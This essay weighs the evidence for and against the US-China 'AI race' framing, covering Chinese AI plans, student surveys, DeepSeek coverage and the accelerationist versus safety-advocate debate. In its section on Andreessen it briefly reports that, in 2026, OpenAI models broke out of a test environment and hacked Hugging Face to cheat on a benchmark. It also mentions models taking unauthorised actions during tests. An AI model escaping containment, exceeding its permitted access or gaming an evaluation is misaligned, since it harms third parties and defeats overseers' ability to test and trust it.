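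If rivals are thought to differ by nature, agreements between them look naive. In the race model, this kind of talk would raise enmity. McInerney's method can't show how common the language is, because the search terms selected for articles about rivalry. The study also didn't measure what readers believed afterwards.

The most concrete harm McInerney describes is to people of Chinese descent in the United States. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which began as a campaign against economic espionage and later included many other cases linked to China. MIT Technology Review found that 88 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. The programme was not about AI safety, but a Chinese-born researcher at an American laboratory who had watched it might hesitate to publicly urge cooperation with Beijing. McInerney didn't test this, and it would be worth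 asking such researchers.

### Profit, belief and truth

Many critics of the race framing point out that the people who promote it profit from it. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the framing a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government support. Profiting from the framing doesn't show that its promoters are insincere or that what they say is false.

A company's interest in warning that China is catching up is a good reason to give the warning little weight, but it doesn't make the claim less likely than it was before. Suppose the company would give the warning with 90 per cent probability if it were true and 80 per cent if it were false, because the warning helps its business either way. A listener who thought the claim 50 per cent likely should then move only to about 53 per cent. If a neutral observer would give the same warning with 90 per cent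 probability if it were true but only 20 per cent if it were false, the listener should move to about 82 per cent.

In 2025, OpenAI told the White House that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI had a commercial reason to say this, but the claim was right and well supported. The Stanford figures that Abiri uses to argue against racing show the same thing. A narrow gap between products doesn't show that the Chinese government is racing towards AGI, and there is much less evidence for that claim.

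According to New Yorker reporting cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars in public money in 2017, warning American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is better evidence of insincerity than a financial interest alone, because the official had heard the pitch and looked back on it, but it is still one person's judgement of Altman's motives.

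Two years before he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors, Zuckerberg was courting the Chinese government and went for a publicised run through Tiananmen Square. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a similar shift by Altman, who told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential" and 15 months later was lobbying against what AI Now calls a minor safety provision. Both men's positions moved with their companies' interests, but this doesn't prove that either was insincere. Altman could support regulation in general and still think a particular bill is bad, and Zuckerberg may have changed his mind about China.

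Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows how hard it is to infer motives from financial interests. Soon after publishing his argument for beating China to AGI, he started an investment fund that mainly invests in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Someone who truly expected AGI to arrive soon would probably make the same investments, so they are weak evidence for the cynical view that the essay was an advertisement.

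## What Chinese plans, media and researchers say about a race

Arguments for building AI quickly often depend on a claim about China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China slows down too, and China won't. Many of the people in the AI industry who used this argument to defend American strategy had just told him that they were not experts on China.

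### A race with one side

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the race narrative in 2018 and made a fuller case against it in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He wrote there, in a sentence Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes more of his argument: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." He found the stronger versions of the race story almost only in the West. He thought there was a race to AGI, but mostly between American companies.

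Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts some of what believers in the race think, finding it plausible that AI will reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. One of his worries is that some officials already expect this while others regard it as fantasy. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had disagreed vastly about how destructive the weapons were.

His "fiction" claim is only about a race to superintelligence. China could compete hard in AI, and even try to lead the world in it, without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. In The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke accept this and call some rivalry inevitable for now.

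He also co-wrote the paper that much of Transformer's reporting on the race relies on, so these sources are less independent than they look. Chinese documents are a better test of his claim.

### What Beijing's plans contain

China's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread the use of AI across many industries, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. If AI is like those technologies, coming second would not be a disaster.

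The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not settled on an approach. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a machine that overtakes people. Six months before the plan's release, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had written that China's leaders had yet to make AGI a national priority or target. The plan's wording is a small move in that direction, though it does not make AGI a priority.

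In 2024 the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that matched the performance of leading Western ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that Beijing responded by pushing harder for businesses to adopt AI. A government intent on reaching AGI first might have funded the two companies instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also report that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

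A secret project would not appear in a public plan, just as the Manhattan Project did not appear in American budget speeches. But a state project to build AGI would need an enormous number of advanced chips in one place, and Transformer found no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power. Rendall and colleagues add that AI does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

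By the same tests, the American government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Private companies do most of the American work towards AGI, so the lack of a state project in China doesn't settle whether Chinese companies are in the race.

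### Signs that China is competing for AGI

Several of those companies say they want AGI, and Transformer names the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba as examples. In late September 2025, about two weeks after the Wire China article, Alibaba's chief executive gave a speech in Hangzhou in front of a giant screen that read "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* described the speech as a sign that China's approach was shifting.

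The announcement also drove Alibaba's shares to historic levels. American companies profit from talking about superintelligence too, so anyone who discounts their statements for that reason should discount Alibaba's as well.

Chinese laboratories have far less money than American ones. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This gap indicates how fast Zhipu can develop AI, but not whether it wants to win a race. American chip controls are also one reason Chinese companies can't simply buy more computing power. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American approach to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If they are right, China's heavy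 investment in robots might be part of a race to AGI that American observers don't recognise as one.

Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, give two further signs of official interest. The Bank of China announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in AI and robotics. Chinese AI leaders have also reportedly been warned to avoid travelling to the United States, in case someone there presses them for secrets or detains them as bargaining chips. The investment is equally consistent with a race and with a plan to spread AI through industry, but the travel warnings are harder to explain if Beijing sees AI only as a general-purpose technology like electricity.

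The gap between the best American and Chinese models is small. A Global Times article of September 2026 put it at 2.7 per cent, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, and said that leading models from both countries had traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025. Stanford's figure for February 2025 was 1.7 per cent, so if the figures are comparable, China caught up quickly and then stopped gaining. A small gap is also poor evidence of an intent to race, because a company can stay close behind the leader simply to sell cheaper products.

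But people who expect a decisive strategic advantage can reasonably reply that if Chinese companies are close behind, Beijing could take over their work as soon as it changed its mind, whatever its earlier plans.

Some specialists also think rivalry matters more in China than its AI plans suggest. In a discussion published by Brookings (2026), Edelman, a guest, said people in both countries use the race to advance other aims. He thought Americans did this more, while in China the race was "more baked into the dynamic". China's 2017 plan did set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

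The evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower point. Up to the spring of 2026, there was no good public evidence of a Chinese state project to reach superintelligence first. The evidence doesn't support the broader idea that Americans invented the competition, and his description of the race to AGI as mainly American has become harder to defend since Alibaba's speech.

### One chip, four readings

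When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated the comparison and described the model as a wake-up call. Much of the American coverage also treated the release as a matter of geopolitics, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared discussion of DeepSeek in four collections of text from the months after the release: official American texts, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, posts on Reddit, and posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. In each collection they looked for the dominant way of talking about chips, data centres and the files that contain a finished model.

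DeepSeek trained its model on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could legally sell it in China. Each group saw something different in it:

- American officials saw a leak. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the export controls, and asked whether restricted chips were also reaching China through Singapore.
- Xinhuanet's writers saw a failed blockade. They accused the United States of trying to strangle Chinese industry and argued that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate.
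- Reddit users mostly saw Nvidia's share price. The company lost nearly $600 billion of its market value on 27 January.
- Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

Officials in both countries emphasized national strength, while people discussing AI on Reddit and Zhihu talked more about money and engineering. This is some evidence that race framing starts with officials, and it fits the finding that American voters didn't ask for it. But these users are enthusiasts, and they may differ from the general public as much as officials do. Summarizing the dominant view in each group also leaves out the people who disagreed with it.

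Liu and Widder use the chip to argue that the race partly creates its own evidence. American officials say that China is racing, so they restrict the chips it can buy. Nvidia makes a weaker chip that complies with the rules. When a Chinese laboratory does well with it, officials cite that success as a reason for more controls. Chinese state media cite the same controls as a reason for technological independence. American officials can then point to this drive for independence as further proof of a race, though Liu and Widder do not describe this last step.

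They find a similar self-reinforcing pattern in spending. The belief that better AI always needs more computing power leads people to pay for data centres, which then seem to confirm the belief. DeepSeek's R1 should have cast doubt on this view, because it had apparently matched American rivals with far less computing power than people thought necessary. American officials concluded instead that they needed to build faster.

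The argument is strongest where officials would have reached the same conclusion whatever happened. If DeepSeek had failed, they could have said that chip controls were working and should stay. If success and failure are both treated as reasons for controls, neither is much evidence about whether controls are wise.

Circular reasoning can still lead to a true conclusion. Someone who always supported a dam still has good reason to repair a leak in it. Whether smugglers moved restricted chips through Singapore is a factual question that customs records could help answer. Liu and Widder go further and write that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". Comparing texts can't show this, because R1's abilities were real and anyone could measure them.

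The study includes little directly about risk, and none of its three themes is safety, so it can't show whether talk of a race pushed safety out of the discussion.

### How American words reach Chinese debates

American race talk might also make caution harder to defend in China, a complaint Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai about the AI Action Plan. One possible reason, which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University gives in *Beyond the AI Race*, is that the race narrative makes it politically difficult to propose cooperation "without appearing to concede advantage". This might be how the loyalty argument looks from Beijing. Xiao also expects the narrative to make each side read the other's precautions as hostile moves. That could be especially dangerous with AI, because a malfunctioning system can look like one that is attacking. Xiao offers no cases or measurements, but writes from a Chinese university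 that takes part in these debates.

Precautions can look hostile, as they did in September 2026 after Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Within days, the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper that publishes in English, ran *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). It reported that Chinese experts saw no real difference between Amodei and the American officials who rejected a slowdown. The experts thought both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

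In the same letter, Amodei asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese laboratories that he accused of copying American models. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude from this that the slowdown was meant to apply mostly to China. A safety advocate in Beijing who agreed with Amodei about the danger would have to explain why they were siding with someone who wanted to keep chips from their country.

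It is less clear that race framing caused the response. The Global Times regularly criticises American policy and might have found fault with a slowdown proposal even if it had never mentioned China. The Foreign Ministry was milder. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called for open and inclusive development and warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hurt efforts to govern AI.

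Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, writes kernels, the low-level code that makes calculations run quickly on a chip. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translated parts of a blog post that Liu wrote that month and that went viral. Liu expected AI to write kernels at least as well as Liu could within a year, but saw no point in holding back, because other companies would build the same systems anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," Liu wrote.

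The race in this passage is between companies. The immediate risk is losing a career, and China's place in the world isn't mentioned. The reasoning is still the same as in Thompson's example, that restraint is useless if the others won't show it. People can reach that conclusion without patriotic language, which is a reason to doubt that changing the language would be enough to slow the race.

Liu Shengyu's post is more hostile towards Anthropic than towards the United States. Liu feared that a few technology companies would keep the best AI for themselves, did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it, and especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems. In the race model this is enmity, and it is aimed at the American company best known for its warnings about AI risk. One blog post can't show how many other Chinese researchers feel the same way, but any who do may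 ignore those warnings because they come from Anthropic.

American actions may matter more than American words. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, and that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. Both decisions make it harder for researchers to work together on safety. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy has shifted back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China saw its technological and economic position. If Chinese leaders relax their rules when they feel behind, American efforts to keep China behind could make Chinese AI less safe.

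Chinese officials have so far kept talking about safety. A Chinese counterpart to the Western safety institutes began work in February 2025, and in July, the same month as the American plan, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance that called for safe and controllable AI. Announcements take little commitment, and a 2024 review of Chinese policy found little state money for safety research. But these announcements are evidence against the idea that American rhetoric has ended discussion of safety in China.

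### What students at two elite universities thought

Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students in April 2024, about half at Tsinghua University and half at Peking University. Many graduates of these universities go on to influential jobs. Corvino and Li compared the students' answers with answers to similar questions in American polls.

| Question | Chinese students | American polls, 2022–2023 |
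|---|---|---|
| Support a pause of at least six months on large AI systems | 35% | 51–61% |
| AI does more good than harm | 80% | 35% |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 55–82% |
| Worry little or not at all about AI's effects on their own life | 49% | 72% |

The students were far more optimistic than Americans about what AI would do for society, yet they supported regulation at least as strongly. Surprisingly, they seem to have worried more than Americans about how AI would affect them personally (last row).

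The students were less concerned about catastrophe. Only 17 per cent thought that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and when Corvino and Li asked them to rank possible causes of human extinction, they put AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans gave a similar ranking in an earlier poll. Forty-three per cent of the students opposed a worldwide pause, slightly more than supported one.

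Sixty-one per cent disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", while 26 per cent agreed. Corvino and Li read this as support for cooperation. People who expected AI to be unsafe in any case would also have disagreed, but there can't have been many of them in such an optimistic group.

These answers don't fit the picture of a rising Chinese elite determined to win at any cost. However, the survey had no question about winning, and a student could want both cooperation on safety and Chinese leadership, as many Americans want both AI rules and an American lead. The survey also predates DeepSeek's R1, the American AI Action Plan and the rapid progress of 2026.

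The students also had a reason to be careful because, although their answers were anonymous, they gave their WeChat IDs to collect a payment of up to 20 yuan (about $2.80). Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of the authorities could have affected the answers, particularly on regulation and cooperation, where most students agreed with government policy. American support for regulation was also high, which suggests that fear is not the only explanation for the students' support for it.

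### What censorship and translation hide

Chinese censors sometimes consider an AI contest too sensitive to show. In 2016 more than 280 million people in China watched Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. When AlphaGo later played the Chinese champion Ke Jie, the authorities warned broadcasters and websites not to show the match live. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, attributes the ban to fear of national humiliation. If that is right, officials may care who wins an AI race even when the Chinese media don't talk about one.

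Censorship can also hide fear of AI. Liu Shengyu cut short a passage about a communist future, remarking that the rest might not get past the censors, and researchers with more serious worries may not publish them at all. Bei Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, studied 20,037 posts about AI ethics on the social network Weibo from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions mostly promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users expressed themselves through emotion, particularly satire. A foreign analyst who counts phrases such as "AI risk" could easily miss concerns expressed as satire.

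This makes it very hard to study whether race framing discourages people in China from discussing AI's risks. A researcher who says nothing about the dangers may fear looking disloyal in a race with America, may fear censorship for unrelated reasons, or may not be worried about AI.

Official denials are also weak evidence. The Chinese government wants the United States to lift its chip controls, so its officials have good reason to say China isn't racing, whether or not it is. Their statements deserve as much skepticism as an American company's warning that China is about to win.

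English-speaking readers also see only what someone has chosen to translate. A dramatic blog post by a DeepSeek researcher is much more likely to reach them than a dull one, and the Global Times writes its English articles for foreigners. Translation can also change a text's meaning. Corvino and Li had to replace "transformative AI" with "frontier AI" because a literal Chinese translation didn't work. The White House calls the subject of its talks with Xi Jinping "superintelligence", as Liu and Widder note, but an American label doesn't show what Chinese officials think they are discussing.

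The remark in Shanghai reached American readers because Samm Sacks happened to be there and repeated it. Nobody outside China knows how often people there make such remarks.

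## How accelerationists and safety advocates describe each other

American arguments about AI risk are much easier to follow than Chinese ones, because accelerationists and safety advocates publish constantly and often write about each other. These descriptions of each other matter for the speech route because if listeners have already heard that people who warn about AI are cultists or lobbyists, the next warning is more embarrassing to give and easier to ignore.

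### Baptists, bootleggers and a toaster

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) gave the best-known accelerationist account of safety advocates. Andreessen wrote the essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023).

Andreessen compares supporters of AI regulation to supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, borrowing a story from economists. Baptists supported the ban because they believed alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. In his comparison, the Baptists are people who truly fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He expects the bootleggers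 to win, and cites the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger.

Andreessen says this happens "even when the Baptists are right". His argument is therefore about who writes the law, and someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent could accept all of it. He also concedes that attacking people's motives is not enough, and promises to consider their arguments.

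Marc Andreessen's main argument against extinction risk is that AI is only code, which people build, own and control. He says it has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. Later events have weakened this argument. Safety advocates worry that AI may take harmful steps towards whatever result its training rewards, which it could do without being alive. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, and the harm to Hugging Face was the same whether or not the models "wanted" anything.

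Andreessen makes a better objection when he asks what would count against the extinction hypothesis, and how anyone would know that danger was near. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar complaint in a talk that Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) describes, calling AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment". Researchers can now study part of that risk experimentally, by watching whether models escape from tests. But showing that a model can hack a company wouldn't show that it could kill everyone, and no experiment can directly measure the chance of extinction.

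Andreessen then questions the motives of people who warn about AI. He suggests that some AI developers exaggerate the danger to advertise the importance of their work, that other people are paid to worry, and that the rest belong to a cult. To support the cult claim, he quotes a definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society, and inserts AI into it in brackets.

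In marginal notes on the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs objected that telling people they are in a cult doesn't answer the question of whether AI will kill them. He shares the essay's conclusion, since he sees no plausible way that AI could kill people.

### What the cult comparison gets right

*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, September 2026) makes a more careful version of the cult charge. Duncan, a software engineer, traces much of the current alarm to the rationalists, a community devoted to clear thinking that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Duncan argues that the community's history, including abusive experiments, matters now that its alumni want the public to trust them on AI.

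According to a summary on a Chinese technology site, Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), the people who assess AI's dangers and the people they assess belong to one core circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. The assessors' warnings may be sincere, but the public also needs declarations of interests, independent replication and outside supervision.

Agreement within a small circle is weaker evidence than it looks. If *n* people's estimates are equally reliable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, forty people's estimates are about as informative as two independent ones. This also applies to investors who read each other's essays and fund each other's companies.

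Worry about AI extends beyond a circle of a few dozen friends in California. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 per cent when the question mentioned losing control of AI, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns*. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The estimates are therefore rough, but they are still evidence of concern outside that circle.

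The resemblance to religion is even weaker evidence. An essay from the Social Science Research Council sets out the stages of an apocalyptic story, beginning with a prophetic warning that urges listeners to prepare. An astronomer who had spotted a real asteroid would give the same kind of warning. Andreessen's essay also has religious features. It calls the development of AI a moral obligation and promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love". The marketing site Adpulp wrote that the essay was no longer PR or promotion but religion.

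### Who gains from regulation

Vice President JD Vance brought the bootlegger argument into official policy at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He added that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He also said this didn't mean dropping all safety concerns.

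That October, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Sacks said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

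The economics behind the charge are sound. If complying with a law costs every AI developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion loses 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million loses half. Sam Altman's proposal to the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models could have put start-ups at this disadvantage.

Rules can also exclude a type of product. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes this objection to the slowdown that Dario Amodei proposed in September. Leavy says the plan requires an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, so Leavy argues that the plan would suppress a whole group of Anthropic's competitors. But this is also a safety problem, because the developer of an open-weight model can't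 take it back if it turns out to be dangerous.

One way to test the charge of regulatory capture is to ask whom a rule would burden most. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it does little to keep out start-ups. Amodei's plan of November 2026 included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. The wait would hurt the leading companies most and could help their followers catch up. Sacks called this plan regulatory capture too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

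Sacks also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). They don't, but a company that slows down alone may lose to a less careful one, so a sincere company has reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Because a cynical company also has reason to want such a rule, voluntary restraint is better evidence of sincerity than support for regulation. The record of voluntary restraint was mixed. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training to investigate after their models took unauthorised actions during tests, but that by 28 August OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model.

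Financial incentives don't settle the matter either. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic hoped for a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A company in that position might not want its staff to say its product could kill everyone. Andreessen could reply that investors may like a dangerous product because it also sounds powerful.

AI companies' interests are a good reason for somebody else to write the rules, as the journalist Timothy Noah concludes in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026). He calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The risk of regulatory capture matters for deciding how to regulate AI but has almost no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

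### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a large model acquires most of its abilities. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog.

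Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no other company would act responsibly. His harshest criticism was therefore of people who agreed with him about the danger. His explanation for the race was competition between companies, and it did not depend on China.

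Two of those people confirmed part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

If Hubinger's estimate is right, "gambling" is a fair description. A 10 per cent chance of killing about eight billion people amounts to 800 million deaths on average, and hardly any of those eight billion agreed to the gamble. Anthropic argues in its defence that others would gamble anyway, at worse odds.

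That defence can be correct, but only if Anthropic's participation doesn't raise the risk from its rivals too much. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if Anthropic finishes first and 20 per cent if a rival does, and that Anthropic has a one in three chance of winning. By taking part, it lowers the overall risk from 20 per cent to about 17. But another strong competitor may make everyone hurry. If Anthropic's presence raises the risk from its rivals to 25 per cent, the overall risk returns to 20 per cent, and above that Anthropic has made the world more dangerous. These figures are invented, but Coxon and his former employer disagree about quantities like these.

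Much of the response was about Coxon himself. Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*), and Elon Musk called it a psy-op. The timing suggests some planning, since the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. But people with something important to announce often brief a newspaper first, and doing so has no bearing on whether the announcement is true. Coxon also left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes it unlikely that he was acting for financial gain.

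*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a more relevant doubt from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Six weeks is a short time to judge a company, but Coxon had worked on the same technology at OpenAI, and his longer-serving colleagues backed his account. Their support is good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, because insiders can all be wrong about the same thing.

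Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon didn't tell readers what to do. This was only partly fair. His posts mentioned a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. He also told TIME that companies should at least agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. (The interview also appeared as The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*.)

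### Denial, or a different order of risks

Safety advocates often accuse accelerationists of denial. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, wrote in October 2025 that many people were "pretending that AI cannot threaten humanity", according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*. The newsletter Nonzero, in *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*, asks whether accelerationists have sound judgement and are intellectually honest.

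The bluntest case for the safety side is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares also defended its conclusion in *The AI Doomers*, an episode of the podcast The Last Invention. The book argues that developers can't choose precisely what AI systems will pursue, because they grow them through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would have no reason to keep people alive. If that is right, it doesn't matter whether America or China builds one first, and accelerationists could cause a disaster simply by being mistaken, without being greedy or dishonest.

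Andreessen's essay only partly supports the charge of denial. He rejects four of the five risks he considers: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence, for example against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

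He then says that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance. He accuses the Chinese Communist Party of seeing AI as a way to control its population and of planning to spread that system abroad. He proposes Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy: "We win, they lose."

Andreessen ranks a Chinese victory as the greatest risk because he has already dismissed extinction. He also rejects the race model's premise that haste makes a disaster more likely, so he sees almost no downside to speed. His warning about China therefore can't persuade someone who thinks American AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone until the two of them settle the argument about extinction.

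Other critics of caution have emphasized China from the start. Leavy writes that a country can win the AI race by owning the open-weight models that others build on or by reaching superintelligence first. He argues that China already leads in open-weight models, and the Chinese model Qwen was downloaded three billion times in six months. In his view, a slowdown would hurt America's chances of winning either way. His argument is about the harm delay would do, so calling it denial of AI risk is inaccurate. But reaching superintelligence first counts as winning only if whoever builds it can control it, which Hubinger doubts.

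The e/acc movement holds a third position. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name "Beff Jezos", helped to start it in 2022. In its early writing, the movement argued that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture more energy and become more complex, including life and civilisation, and that people should help this process along. Even if the physics is right, it describes what tends to happen and can't show that the outcome would be good. The theory also has nothing to do with America or China. Its supporters can want AI at full speed without any patriotic reason, so refuting the case for racing China would not refute their position.

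### Doomers, decels and everyone else

Accelerationists commonly call their opponents "doomers" or "decels". A doomer expects AI to end in catastrophe, and a decel, short for decelerationist, wants to slow it down. A person can be one without being the other. Hubinger is a doomer by most people's standards but works for a company that builds advanced AI. Someone who wants to slow AI down to protect jobs is a decel but may never have thought about extinction.

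Coxon told TIME that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", because the heads of the leading companies had said the same things in public. Altman and Amodei signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

Several people in these arguments fit neither camp:

- Alan Jacobs thinks extinction is implausible but objects to companies developing AI without regulation.
- Nathan Hamiel writes a blog that calls itself a warning label for emerging technology. In Hamiel (2026), *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, he calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous".
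- Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, and also said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the Trump administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.
- Musk warned years ago that competition over AI could cause a world war, dismissed Coxon's resignation as a psy-op, and backed Amodei's call for a slowdown within days, all while running an AI company.

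Some safety advocates also want America to stay ahead of China, which the word "decel" hides.

The labels do more harm when they replace an answer. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A useful reply would give a lower probability and a reason for it, such as an ability AI lacks or a safeguard he overlooked. Calling him a "doomer" describes the person instead. It lets people avoid giving a probability and shifts the discussion from how likely the event is to why Coxon believes it.

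Andreessen's categories make this worse because they assign a discrediting motive to nearly everyone who warns about AI, so the motive can't help anyone tell a true warning from a false one. By his account, a person who is paid to warn about AI is probably a bootlegger, and a person who gains nothing is a Baptist or a member of the cult. Critics could call Coxon a fanatic because he gave up his shares, but if he had kept them, they could have said he was promoting his company.

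Safety advocates can likewise dismiss an optimist who invests in AI as self-interested and one who doesn't as in denial. Jacobs points out that Andreessen gets richer if AI succeeds, and the essay's demand for few rules on start-ups suits him as an investor in them. His financial interest is a reason to check his claims, just as companies' interests are a reason to check their warnings about China.

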